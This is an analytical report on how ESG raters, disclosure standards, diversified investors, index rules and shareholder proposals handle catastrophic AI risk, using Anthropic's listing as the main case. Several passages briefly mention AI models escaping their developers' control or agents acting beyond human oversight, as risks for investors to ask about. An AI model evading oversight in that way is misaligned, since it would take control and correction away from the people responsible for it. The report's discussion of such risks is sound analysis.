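General warnings, like the sentence about existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus, probably matter less to a rating than policies or incidents. An analyst could cite such a warning to justify a higher exposure score, but would have to explain the change in writing.

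Lupu found that Anthropic discloses meaningful information on safety, privacy and cybersecurity, but much less on conflicts of interest, intellectual property and compliance controls. Anthropic publishes no comprehensive ESG report. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions by August, according to Fortune's *AI giants are quiet on climate* (2026). Anthropic could probably therefore improve its rating by publishing ordinary corporate policies, without making its models any safer.

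### What other raters and standards cover

MSCI, a larger competitor of Sustainalytics, gives companies letter grades from AAA to CCC. According to MSCI's *Which ESG Issues Mattered Most?*, analysts choose four to eight "key issues" for each industry, such as "Privacy & Data Security" and "Product Safety & Quality". MSCI scores each company relative to its industry, so a safety problem that all frontier developers share would barely affect their grades. The same problem could raise every developer's Sustainalytics score, because that scale is absolute.

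S&P Global's *Materiality Core Subjects* (2025) also treats information security as a separate subject, meaning the protection of a company's own IT systems from attack and disruption. A developer could fully protect its own systems and still release a model that helps criminals attack others.

ESG raters disagree even about ordinary companies. In 2022 Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six raters and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their scores, while different agencies' credit ratings are almost identical. Investors should therefore be cautious about treating one rater's view of Anthropic as a consensus.

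Reporting standards determine what companies publish. The SASB standards, which many American companies follow voluntarily, cover 77 industries. SASB's *Materiality Finder* lists broad categories such as "Data Security" and "Product Quality & Safety". The standard for software companies also includes "managing systemic risks from technology disruptions", but under that heading companies report outages and customer downtime.

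SASB has a more suitable category, "Critical Incident Risk Management", for unlikely accidents that could badly harm people outside the company. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear power operators report under it, but software companies do not. If SASB extended it to frontier developers, investors could compare the developers' safety policies and containment failures as they compare emergency planning at chemical plants.

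The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) now maintains the SASB standards. Its own general standard requires companies to disclose any sustainability risk that could reasonably be expected to affect their cash flow, access to finance or cost of capital. This requirement is broad enough to cover the risk of an AI accident that leads to a ban. But the ISSB's standards are binding only in countries that have adopted them, and the United States has not adopted them.

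The European Union goes further by requiring companies to report the harm they do to others. In December 2025 its lawmakers agreed to limit the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover. The body that drafts the standards proposed cutting the mandatory data points by about 60%. The topics closest to AI safety are "Consumers and end-users" and "Affected communities". A company must also report serious impacts that no listed topic covers, so an AI developer could not dismiss catastrophic risk just because it isn't listed.

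The EU names loss of control as a risk in its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the code agree to assess that risk, but they report mainly to regulators.

The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), launched with United Nations support in 2006, commit thousands of investors to considering ESG issues. The six principles let investors decide which issues matter, so a signatory could make AI safety central to its work or ignore it.

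None of the frameworks in the table has a category for catastrophic AI risk, misalignment or frontier safety policies.

| Framework | Nearest categories | How an AI catastrophe could count |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainalytics | "Product Governance", "Data Privacy and Cybersecurity", "Business Ethics" | As a threat to the developer's value |
| MSCI | "Product Safety & Quality", "Privacy & Data Security" | As a risk that is larger or smaller than at similar companies |
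| SASB, software | "Managing systemic risks from technology disruptions" | As an interruption of service |
| ISSB, general standard | None specific to AI | As a threat to cash flow or the cost of capital |
| European standards | "Consumers and end-users", "Affected communities" | As severe harm to people |
| PRI | None | As any issue the investor chooses to consider |

### Financial and double materiality in an extinction

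Most of these frameworks use financial materiality, which means an issue counts if it could harm the company. The European standards use double materiality, under which an issue also counts if the company could harm people or the environment, even if it never loses money as a result.

If AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction, that risk would be as financially material to a bakery as to Anthropic, so including it in both companies' ratings would not help an investor choose between them.

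Under double materiality, the bakery has nothing to report because it doesn't contribute to the danger. Anthropic's contribution depends on what would happen without it. If the company closed, other developers would take over many of its customers and researchers, so the chance of extinction might fall only from 5% to 4.8%. On that assumption, Anthropic's existence still causes about 16 million expected deaths (0.2% of 8.2 billion people). For its shareholders, a 0.2% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of about $3 billion at the offer price, and 0.2% is far below the SEC staff's 5% yardstick.

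Anthropic would dispute the direction of this effect. The company has long argued that powerful AI is coming anyway and that the world is safer if developers who care about safety are among the leaders. If its research and example lower the chance of extinction from 5.2% to 5%, then by the same calculation it saves an expected 16 million lives. A double-materiality report would require the company to give evidence for its argument, though it would not settle the dispute.

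Almost any biology or software company might have to report on extinction, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to about eight expected deaths. The European standards make this problem worse because they put severity ahead of likelihood for possible human rights violations, and no violation is more severe than killing everyone. To keep such reports useful, regulators would have to set a minimum probability or require evidence that the danger is plausible.

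### Scorecards made for AI safety

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, seven experts graded nine AI developers on safety itself, using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and "Existential Safety". The institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, wants to create reputational pressure on companies that might otherwise put profit first.

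eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. Their scores were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 on a scale where an A is worth 4 points. Meta rose to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. In Existential Safety, no company did better than a C−, and most got a D or worse.

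The same company can therefore rank best of nine on safety and be rated a high risk to its investors, because the two ratings measure different things.

| | Sustainalytics rating | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How much of the company's value is at risk? | How responsibly does the company develop AI? |
| Who decides | The rater's analysts | Seven outside experts |
| Anthropic's result | High risk | C+, first of nine |
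| Anthropic's safety policy | Counts as a formal framework for managing risk | Criticised for weaker commitments to pause |
| Loss of control | No separate category | Part of "Existential Safety" |

A rater who checks only whether a company has a safety policy would miss changes that weaken it. Lupu counts the Responsible Scaling Policy in Anthropic's favour, but the index's reviewers urged the company to reverse the changes in version 3.0, which had weakened its commitment to pause development. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such commitments.

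The Future of Life Institute also identifies facts that a governance analyst could use. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear who could stop a release without the executives' agreement. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which is relevant to anyone buying SpaceX shares. An ESG rating of SpaceX would also have to cover rockets and satellites, so xAI's safety work might have little effect on the overall rating.

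The index also has weaknesses. An organisation that campaigns on AI risk chose the panel, which includes outspoken critics of the industry such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger. The experts could weight the evidence however they chose, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so it leaves out the hacking incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July.

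eWeek recommends the index to businesses that are comparing AI suppliers. There is little public sign that investors use it. PitchBook's scorecard for frontier developers, for example, has no category for safety. An investor could still use the index when deciding which questions to ask a company.

*Silicon Boundaries* (Thomä and Caldecott, 2026) is a framework for investors by two researchers in sustainable finance. It adapts the idea of planetary boundaries, the environmental limits that humanity should not cross, to how much disruption from AI a society can absorb. The first version has 45 boundaries in nine categories, which range from elections and mental health to "Safety, Security, & the State's Monopoly on Violence". The framework also covers loss of control, in the form of AI agents acting beyond human oversight.

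In November they applied the framework to Anthropic. Caldecott reports that the company's business is directly relevant to 20 of the 45 boundaries. It may ease the pressure on four, may add to it on eight, and has mixed implications for the other eight. He credits Anthropic for its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons and for letting two outside evaluators publish findings without its approval, although it can require redactions. He counts its continuous release of new models against it, since they may come too fast for regulators.

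These numbers don't support an overall judgment, because a boundary on mental health counts as much as one on agents escaping oversight. The framework's main advantage is that it separates the risk to AI investments from the risk of harm to society. An investor can then consider a future in which AI shares do well while society becomes less safe, which a rating based on company value is likely to miss. For investors who have not yet taken a position, the Smith School's *Silicon Boundaries* page has a tool that turns their answers to questions about AI into a draft statement of beliefs.

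### What ESG ratings were meant to measure

The raters' defence is that they never promised to measure harm to the world. MSCI lists its focus on financial materiality as a distinguishing feature of its ratings, and Sustainalytics defines its rating as a measure of risk to a company's economic value. On this view, a critic who complains that the Anthropic rating ignores extinction wants it to measure something it was not meant to measure. The raters' analysts also have no special ability to judge whether a model is aligned, a question on which leading AI researchers disagree.

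This defence is fair, but savers may still assume that a fund with good ESG ratings owns companies that do little harm. In 2021 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that MSCI had upgraded McDonald's after removing carbon emissions from the company's rating, because it judged that climate change posed little risk to the company's business. An AI developer whose models endangered everyone could in principle receive a good rating for the same reason, if those models were unlikely to cost its shareholders much.

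Raters also sometimes measure a company's effects on the world when they can calculate them. Richter reports that Sustainalytics estimates Nvidia's conduct is consistent with 2.5°C of global warming and Meta's with 2.3°C. Such estimates are possible because scientists can work out roughly how much warming a ton of carbon dioxide causes. Nobody can yet calculate how much a new AI model adds to the chance of a catastrophe, so for now a numerical score for extinction risk would mostly reflect the opinions of whoever produced it.

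Raters could more easily include disasters that people survive, since these could ruin a developer and so belong in a financial rating. The obstacle is that the Sustainalytics method assumes companies that manage ESG risks well should be worth more in the long run. This is plausible for pollution or bribery, because regulators, courts and customers can eventually make the company lose money. It is much less plausible for extinction, or for any disaster whose damages exceed the developer's value.

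## Why a diversified owner might care more than a stock analyst

If an AI developer causes more damage than it can pay for, other people and companies bear the rest. A pension fund that owns shares in the developer probably owns shares in many of those companies too. The fund would then bear losses that an analyst who values only the developer leaves out.

Robert Monks and Nell Minow brought the term "universal owner" into use in the 1990s for a diversified investor. James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed the idea in 2000, arguing that such an investor in effect owns the economy, so its returns depend on how well the economy works (Gosling 2024, *Universal Owners and Climate Change*). A universal owner may therefore want one company to earn less if that company is harming the others it owns.

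The law professor Jeffrey Gordon turned the idea into advice for fund managers in *Systematic Stewardship* (2022). He observes that if Burger King improves its restaurants, it will probably take customers from McDonald's, and an index fund that owns both gains little. He argues that the fund should focus instead on systematic risks, which it can't remove by diversifying. He names climate change, financial crises and, more tentatively, social instability. AI isn't on his list, which he published a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

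Jon Lukomnik and Hawley included AI in a 2021 list of systemic risks, alongside climate change, resistance to antibiotics, deforestation, gender diversity and mining safety. They argue that the whole market becomes more valuable if investors can reduce such risks. But AI's inclusion in such a broad list doesn't show that it endangers a whole portfolio. Gosling also notes that critics on the political right suspect universal owners of using "systemic risk" to promote progressive causes.

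### A release that helps one company and endangers the rest

Suppose a fund has 3% of its money in one frontier AI developer and 97% in other assets. Releasing a powerful model early would raise the developer's value by 20%, but it would also add a probability p of a catastrophe that makes the developer's shares worthless and halves the value of the fund's other assets.

If nothing goes wrong, the fund will be worth 0.03 × 1.2 + 0.97, or 1.006 times its original value. After a catastrophe it will be worth 0.97 × 0.5, or 0.485 times. The fund breaks even on average when

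(1 − p) × 1.006 + p × 0.485 = 1

which gives p = 0.006/0.521, or about 1.2%. An investor who owns only the developer breaks even when (1 − p) × 1.2 = 1, at a probability of 16.7%. If the early release adds a 5% chance of catastrophe, the developer's shares gain 14% on average and the fund loses 2%. An analyst could then be right to raise the developer's price target because of a decision that its diversified shareholders should oppose.

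The example assumes that everyone knows p, that the catastrophe happens at once or never, and that it hits all other assets equally. It also leaves out any benefit other companies get from the new model. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Added probability above which the fund loses |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| Everything else falls by 10% instead of 50% | 4.5% |
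| The developer makes up 10% of the fund | 3.5% |
| The release also raises the value of everything else by 1% | 3.0% |
| The release also raises the value of everything else by 5% | 9.6% |
| Three quarters of the developer's gain comes from competitors in the fund | 0.3% |
| Savers live entirely on the fund and are averse to risk (γ = 3) | 0.4% |
| The catastrophe kills everyone | 0.6% |

The fund has 97% of its money outside the developer, so a 1% gain on those holdings is worth more to it than a 20% gain at the developer. A universal owner who expects AI to make the whole economy more productive therefore has a reason to want faster releases.

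A pension fund has a financial interest in preventing extinction, because prevention makes the pensions it owes more likely to reach living people. That interest is small compared with what its savers have at stake. Some people object that extinction is irrelevant to a fund because it leaves no portfolio to protect. This is a good reason not to buy a hedge, but it doesn't apply to prevention. Gordon points out that the people behind a fund also have interests apart from their portfolios, and staying alive is presumably the largest.

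In the 2026 expert panel's median forecasts, rapid AI progress adds about 0.9 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, compared with slow progress. That increase covers every release by every developer, so on these estimates a single early release is unlikely to add 1.2 percentage points.

By 2050 the difference is four points. With the example's other figures applied to the whole industry, a fund would still gain if rapid progress raised the value of everything else by more than about 1.6%, or about 7% for savers with γ = 3. This comparison is rough, because the panel didn't forecast share prices and rapid progress may coincide with other changes that affect the danger. But on the median forecast, a universal owner has no clear financial reason to slow the whole industry.

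The financial case is much stronger for cheap safety measures. Suppose better security or more testing would cost the developer 1% of its value. That would cost the fund 0.03%, so the measure pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points. For someone who owns only the developer, it would have to lower the chance by 1 percentage point.

### Whether the argument works for AI

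Gosling proposes two tests for deciding when universal owners should act. First, credible evidence must link reducing the risk to better risk-adjusted returns for the whole portfolio. Second, investors must be able to reduce the risk without exposing clients to excessive costs.

AI fits the first test better than climate change does in one respect. Gordon notes that no single oil company can cause a climate shock, whereas the failure of one bank, Lehman Brothers, hurt investors across the economy in 2008. An AI catastrophe could also start with one company, since a single model might help someone start a pandemic. An owner would then have a direct reason to care about how one developer behaves.

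The weak point is evidence, since economists can study past banking crises but nobody has observed an AI catastrophe. If Yann LeCun is right to put the chance of doom below 0.01%, preventing it would not justify even the cheap safety measure above. A fund would then have to justify the measure by the smaller, more likely disasters it might prevent. If the median AI researcher is right, the risk is probably high enough to justify many such measures.

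The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita has raised two objections to universal ownership, which Gosling discusses in connection with the climate. One is that investors discount distant losses so heavily that they will do too little about them. At a discount rate of 8%, a loss in thirty years counts for only 10% as much as the same loss today. This objection is weaker for AI if the danger arrives sooner, because a loss in ten years still counts for 46%.

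Tallarita also found that the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds earn only 8% of their revenue in India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, although more than half of humanity lives there. An engineered pandemic would probably spread to rich countries and hurt those funds badly, but a cyberattack that ruined a poor country's power grid might barely affect them.

The second test, whether investors can reduce the danger, is harder to pass. The legal scholar Madison Condon imagined shareholders forcing ExxonMobil, whose products cause about 1% of global emissions, to cut production sharply. She calculated that a diversified investor would gain even if Exxon's own value collapsed. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock replied that other oil producers, including state-owned ones, could pump more.

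Competitors could replace a frontier developer in the same way. If Anthropic delayed a model, its customers might move to OpenAI, which is still private, or to Chinese developers whose shares few Western pension funds own. In the example, if a competitor has a 50% chance of creating the same danger anyway, the fund should tolerate about twice as much risk from the early release.

A universal owner could try to solve this problem by asking every listed developer to meet the same safety standard. Competition authorities might object if large shareholders persuaded rivals to slow down together. Gordon expects each asset manager to decide separately, and he argues that avoiding damage to the whole economy helps consumers as well as shareholders. This defence is more convincing for a common safety test than for a common delay, because a delay would keep useful products off the market.

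Company directors may resist too. Kahan and Rock stress that directors owe their duties to their own company. Alphabet's directors can't easily justify harming its long-term prospects by pointing out that its shareholders also own banks and airlines. In his reply, Gordon (2023) accepted that asset managers face practical and political limits, but argued that law and practice had already moved beyond this focus on a single firm. The obstacle is smaller at Anthropic, whose directors must already weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct.

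Gosling concludes that investors have very little power over the climate and should set modest goals, such as supporting better public policy. Paul Rissman of the advocacy group Rights CoLab defends more ambitious efforts in *WWFD (what would a fiduciary do)?* (Rissman). For AI, modest goals seem more realistic, because a few companies train the leading models and governments can regulate them all at once, while an investor can influence only those whose shares it owns.

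### Why a fund manager may still do nothing

Asset managers keep very little of any benefit from their stewardship. Suppose a manager runs $1 trillion in index funds for a yearly fee of 0.03%. If its work with AI developers adds 0.1% to the portfolio's value, clients gain $1 billion but the manager's yearly fees rise by only $300,000, which might pay for one or two specialists. Each manager also has a reason to wait for someone else to do the work.

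*Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* (2019) argues that fund managers' incentives run against their clients' interest in preventing catastrophes, and that universal owners end up financing conduct that harms them. BlackRock may be an example of such a manager, since it earns fees from managing money invested in AI infrastructure. In October 2025, a group of investors that included BlackRock agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. A slower AI industry could reduce the profit on that purchase.

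Managers also owe duties to each fund separately. A technology fund with 40% of its money in the developer from the example would gain from the early release unless that release added more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. A firm that runs both this fund and a broad index fund could have good reasons to vote their shares differently.

The duty to seek financial returns is less of an obstacle for a broad fund. Gosling explains that the duty applies to the whole portfolio, so trustees may accept a loss at one company to protect the others. Gordon goes further, arguing that pension managers who ignore systematic risk are failing to maximise risk-adjusted returns. But trustees would have to show that they expected a financial benefit, and estimates of the danger vary so widely that many will find it safer to do what other trustees do.

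Large managers also have political reasons for caution. Gordon therefore recommends "rational reticence", in which index fund managers would mostly react to other shareholders' proposals and support better disclosure. They could also publish the kind of proposal they would back. For AI, a manager could announce that it will support any proposal for a developer to report incidents in which its models escaped control. This would take little effort and would encourage smaller investors to write such a proposal.

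### What asset owners told Morningstar

Morningstar's 2026 survey covered more than 500 asset owners in 11 countries, who together hold over $20 trillion. The figures in the table come from *Private market appetite hits record high as AI risk reshapes portfolios* (Randall, 2026).

| Concern | Share of asset owners |
|---|---|
| Inflation | 76% |
| High AI valuations and capital spending | 73% |
| Changes in generative AI | 71% |
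| Disruption to energy and supply chains | 66% |
| Concentration of the market because of AI | 65% |
| Dependence on a few very large technology providers | 63% |
| Environmental effects of AI | 25% |

These asset owners pay attention to AI, but the concerns in the table are mostly about losing money. The environmental figure had doubled from 12% a year earlier, so owners sometimes take up a concern about society quickly. In Morningstar's *Asset Owners Increase U.S. and Private Market Exposure as AI Risks Rise* (2026), Lindsey Stewart, who directs its research on institutions, also mentioned concerns about governance at leading AI companies.

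The survey came out on 16 September, eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so most owners had probably answered before that month's warnings. Their concerns can change quickly. Chief Investment Officer's *Global Asset Owners Rethink Asset Allocation Amid Market Uncertainty* reported that 76% of asset owners considered trade disputes material in 2025. A year later, trade disputes were no longer among the top three global issues.

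Morningstar had also interviewed 25 asset owners in March and April. *Asset Owner Perspectives Survey 2026* (Gast, Stafford and Stewart, 2026) describes AI, inflation and interest rates as more of an "existential concern" for these owners than geopolitical conflict, but "existential" here means a threat to portfolios. An Australian pension fund liked property and infrastructure because "AI is not going to displace a building". These assets are sensible protection against AI taking a company's customers, but an office building would lose most of its value if a pandemic killed its tenants.

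One American corporate pension plan wanted better data on how damage to oceans and soil affects "the ability of the Earth to support the human race". So it already accepts that a danger to humanity can be relevant to a pension fund, at least when the danger is environmental.

### What large institutions have published

Many large asset managers treat AI risk as a matter of valuation. Lauricella (2026) reports in *Markets Brief* that Vanguard worries earnings from AI will disappoint shareholders. BlackRock's research institute describes AI as one of several "mega forces" that are changing growth and investment. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *AI-conscious asset allocation* recommends choosing AI companies carefully, spreading AI risk across different kinds of assets and reconsidering old assumptions about diversification. These steps may help in a market crash, but much less in a catastrophe.

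Capital Group, which manages about $3.6 trillion, has a method that could be used for catastrophes. In *Q&A* (Lauricella, 2026), its economist Jared Franz describes a team called Night Watch that works out how four scenarios for a major risk would affect the firm's portfolios. Franz says the team began studying the coronavirus in 2019. Its scenarios varied in the severity of the outbreak and the amount of government support, and one combined a large pandemic with generous support.

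Night Watch is now studying the AI boom and data centres as market risks. It could study an AI disaster the same way, by varying how severe the accident is and how strictly governments respond. The team doesn't try to predict which scenario will happen, so it wouldn't have to settle the dispute over probabilities first. Portfolio managers would still need some view of the odds before changing what they own.

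Other institutions have published expectations for how companies should use AI responsibly. In 2023, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, asked companies for board accountability, transparency and sound risk management. Legal & General's asset management arm also focuses on governance, risk management and transparency. Federated Hermes's 2019 expectations on AI and data emphasised privacy, bias and accountability. Schroders' 2022 priorities for talks with companies had six themes, including climate change and human rights, but none devoted to AI.

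A stewardship team could ask about loss of control, meaning a model escaping its developer's control, under a heading as broad as "risk management". But a developer could satisfy such a broad request by describing how it checks a hiring tool for bias. An investor who wants to know whether a model could escape control has to ask that specifically.

Norges Bank Investment Management is the clearest test of the theory, because it calls itself a universal owner. Gosling reports that it compared climate scenarios and found it would lose more if governments delayed action than if the world stayed on a path to 2°C of warming. It has also estimated that a fall in AI shares could cut the fund's value by roughly a third. It could estimate its losses from a serious AI accident the same way, and publish the result without endorsing anyone's p(doom).

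Researchers have been more willing than most large institutions to treat catastrophe as a subject for investors. *Financing Our Final Hour* (Kemp, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) finds legal, ethical and economic grounds for institutional investors to manage global risks, including those from dangerous new technologies. The University of Cambridge has also brought pension funds and endowments together to work on systemic risks that no fund could address alone. The project description lists climate change, biodiversity and antibiotic resistance, "and more". AI would fit the project's purpose, but the funds would have to agree to make it a priority. Among well-known investors, the most explicit warnings about AI killing people have come from individual hedge fund managers, who make concentrated bets and are not universal owners.

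### How index rules make funds buy a developer

An index fund's manager has to buy shares in the companies that the index provider adds. Providers typically consider a company's size, where its shares are listed, and how many the public can trade. Some also require a record of profits. A frontier developer can meet all these requirements without showing that its models are safe.

The provider announces when a company will join the index. The fund then sells a little of everything else it owns and buys the new shares, usually at the closing price just before the change takes effect, because the index will measure the company's return from that price. Traders who expect this demand may buy the shares earlier and sell them to the index funds at a profit.

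On 10 December 2026, three weeks after its listing, Anthropic will complete the 15 trading days it needs to join the Nasdaq 100. The S&P 500's twelve-month rule would keep it out until at least November 2027. Bryan (2026), in *Inside the Anthropic IPO*, argues that indexes need to reflect major listings quickly. An index that leaves out a company worth $1.5 trillion no longer represents the market well. But fast entry gives investors little time to learn how the company behaves once it is public.

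Many indexes count only the shares that the public can trade. Suppose the tradable shares of the companies already in an index are worth $70 trillion. The shares Anthropic sold were worth $81.3 billion at the offer price, so they would make up about 0.12% of the index, and a $500 billion fund tracking the index would buy about $580 million of them. If early investors and employees later sold enough for half of the company to trade publicly, Anthropic's weight would rise to about 1.1% at the same share price. The fund would then have to buy another $4.7 billion, even if the company's safety record had worsened.

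The law usually doesn't force a manager to copy an index exactly, but a manager who leaves out a large company risks falling well behind the index. If Anthropic made up 1.1% of the index and its shares doubled, a fund without them would trail by about 1.1 percentage points, more than 30 times a yearly fee of 0.03%. A New Zealand pension fund gave Morningstar a similar reason for continuing to invest in American growth. The fund said that ignoring this growth would have an enormous opportunity cost, especially for an index manager, "because we don't stock pick".

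An index fund manager can't respond to an AI developer's safety failure by selling the company's shares unless the index provider removes it from the index or clients choose a different index. A manager worried about what a developer is doing can still vote the fund's shares, talk to the directors or ask governments to act.

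## Shareholder votes, engagement and who holds control

Most votes at a company's annual meeting concern routine business, such as electing directors and approving executives' pay. Shareholders can also add their own proposals, which gives a worried investor one way to ask a developer about loss of control over its AI systems.

### How a shareholder proposal works

In the United States, SEC Rule 14a-8 requires companies to put qualifying shareholder proposals on the ballot. A person who has owned $2,000 of a company's shares for three years, or $25,000 for one year, can submit a proposal of up to 500 words. The company prints it, usually with the board's reply, and everyone who owns voting shares can vote on it.

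A company may exclude a shareholder proposal from the vote on several grounds. The one most likely to affect proposals about AI is "ordinary business", which covers managers' everyday decisions. A proposal to delay a particular model would probably fall under it. A request for a report on how the board oversees dangerous models has a better chance of reaching a vote.

Most shareholder proposals are advisory because state law gives directors the job of running the company, and a binding order from shareholders would usually be invalid. A board can ignore even a majority vote, although its members may then lose support at the next election. Shareholders can bind a company by changing its bylaws, but such attempts often fail by wide margins. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) reports that binding proposals for board committees on sustainability and diversity averaged 0.9% support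 at Coca-Cola, Ford and Levi Strauss.

Shareholders can resubmit a losing proposal the next year only if it won at least 5% of the vote on its first try, 15% on its second, or 25% on its third or any later try.

### What changed for the 2026 season

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal usually asked SEC staff whether they agreed that it had legal grounds. The staff's answer did not bind a court, but companies and shareholders mostly accepted it. In November 2025 the staff stopped answering almost all of these requests. A company could still obtain a letter of no objection by stating that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, and the staff did not check that claim. The staff stopped issuing those letters in August 2026, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). Companies must still notify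 the SEC when they exclude a proposal.

From November, companies could ask the SEC staff for a view on only one ground for excluding a proposal, that state law does not allow it. No company did so during the season. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, had suggested that Delaware law may give shareholders no right to make advisory proposals. If courts agreed, companies incorporated there could exclude nearly all such proposals.

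An earlier change, from February 2025, may matter more for catastrophic risk. SEC staff said they would consider whether a social issue was significant to the particular company, not to society. This makes it harder for shareholders to ask about a danger that falls mainly on outsiders. Alphabet, for example, could argue that an engineered pandemic is not significant to its business because it earns most of its money from advertising.

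Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, down from 951 a year earlier, according to Mayer Brown's *The 2026 Proxy Season Shareholder Proposal Trends* (2026). *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (Patterson, Harrison and Kalb, 2026) found that the number reaching a vote fell only modestly, partly because many companies preferred a vote they expected to win easily to a legal dispute. Westcott calculates that companies excluded 22% of proposals, compared with 24% in 2025.

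Amazon used its new freedom to exclude shareholder proposals more than most companies did. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve, and the SEC staff agreed with it on only five. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, including one on responsible AI, and none reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The SOC Investment Group, a coalition of union funds, urged shareholders to vote against the directors responsible for the exclusions, but the campaign had little effect.

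Shareholders can also sue to get a proposal onto the ballot. Six did so in 2026. Three of the companies settled, and judges ordered one of the other three to include the proposal. A lawsuit costs far more than a letter to the SEC, so this route favours large pension funds over small investors. Further changes are likely. The SEC is moving to end federal oversight of such votes, though Microsoft has agreed to preserve proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

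### Pressure on the proxy advisers

A large fund may have to vote on tens of thousands of questions a year, so many funds buy advice from proxy advisers. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Republican politicians accuse them of pushing companies towards environmental and social goals at investors' expense. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to examine the advisers' practices.

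Texas passed a law that makes proxy advisers disclose more when their recommendations don't rest purely on shareholders' financial interests. According to Westcott, over a dozen other states have pursued similar laws. Judges have blocked the laws in Texas, Indiana and Kansas for now, at least as they apply to ISS and Glass Lewis. A smaller adviser, the advocacy group As You Sow, responded to the Texas law by temporarily recommending that shareholders vote with management on every question at companies based or incorporated in Texas. SpaceX is incorporated there, so an investor who followed this advice automatically would side with Elon Musk's board on any AI proposal.

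ISS has become much less willing to support environmental and social proposals. Excluding proposals from conservative groups, it backed 72% in 2021, 55% in 2024, 13% in 2025 and 18% in 2026. Most of the fall came before the Texas law took effect, so that law can't explain it. Proposals had become more prescriptive, and many investors had lost interest in the subjects. Glass Lewis plans to replace its single house recommendation with advice tailored to each client in 2027.

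### What shareholders have asked about AI

The table shows prominent shareholder proposals on AI since 2023. For Alphabet in 2026, the last column comes from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the official vote counts, and excludes the founders' shares that carry ten votes each.

| Company and year | Proponent | Request | Subject | In favour | Excluding insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
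| Microsoft, 2023 | Arjuna Capital | Report on false content made with AI | Misinformation | 21% | – |
| Apple, 2024 | AFL-CIO | Report on the company's use of AI and its ethical rules | Jobs and ethics | 37% | – |
| Netflix, 2024 | AFL-CIO | Similar report | Jobs and ethics | 43% | – |
| Alphabet, 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Report on false content made with AI | Misinformation | 18% | – |
| Meta, 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Similar report | Misinformation | 17% | – |
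| Microsoft, 2024 | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on data used to train AI | Data | 36% | – |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Faith-based and other investors | Report on checks against misuse by customers | Military use and surveillance | 26% | – |
| Alphabet, 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on data used to train AI | Data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Vancity | Report on false content made with AI | Misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
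| Alphabet, 2026 | United Church of Canada pension plan | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | Board oversight | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Inspire Investing | Report on water used for AI | Environment | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta, 2026 | National Legal and Policy Center | Report on data used to train AI | Data | 10.2% | – |
| Amazon, 2026 | – | Report on data centres and emissions targets | Environment | 18.4% | – |
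| Amazon, 2026 | – | Create a council of workers to advise on AI | Jobs | 0.001% | – |
| Palantir, 2026 | Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace and others | Assess effects on human rights | Military use and surveillance | – | 56% |

None of these proposals covered misalignment, loss of control or a global catastrophe. According to Patterson and colleagues, AI proposals usually concern board oversight, unethical use of data, inaccurate information, the environment and workers. In June, Walmart's shareholders also rejected a proposal on AI and workers' well-being (Reuters' *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report*, 2026).

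Some shareholder requests are broad enough to include catastrophic risk. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Alphabet to assess risks to its finances "and to public welfare" from the improper use of outside data, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. A proposal that applied the same wording to models that escape control would be about catastrophic risk. Another proposal would have made Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI, and the committee could then have taken up loss of control. Only about one in nine outside votes supported it, so it would have lost even without the founders' extra votes.

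Westcott notes that shareholder proposals on new topics often do badly, so proponents prefer subjects that have already attracted votes. If a first proposal on loss of control over AI received 4% of the vote, it would fall below the 5% threshold, and the company could then exclude similar proposals for three years.

Founders' votes make these thresholds much harder to meet. Westcott and Glass Lewis both put the training data proposal among the most successful on AI in 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* expects it to return in 2027, but after two votes it needs 15% support to do so, and it got 12.3% of the votes for and against. If the holders of all the ten-vote shares opposed it, it would have needed about 47% of the other votes to reach 15%. Meeting the 25% threshold after a third vote would require about 78%.

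### How the advisers and large managers voted

In 2026 ISS supported the training data proposals at Alphabet and Meta but opposed those on misinformation and board oversight at Alphabet. The data proposals asked companies only to report on a risk, and ISS may have preferred them because that request was narrower. The risk of using other people's data is also easy to connect to copyright and privacy lawsuits.

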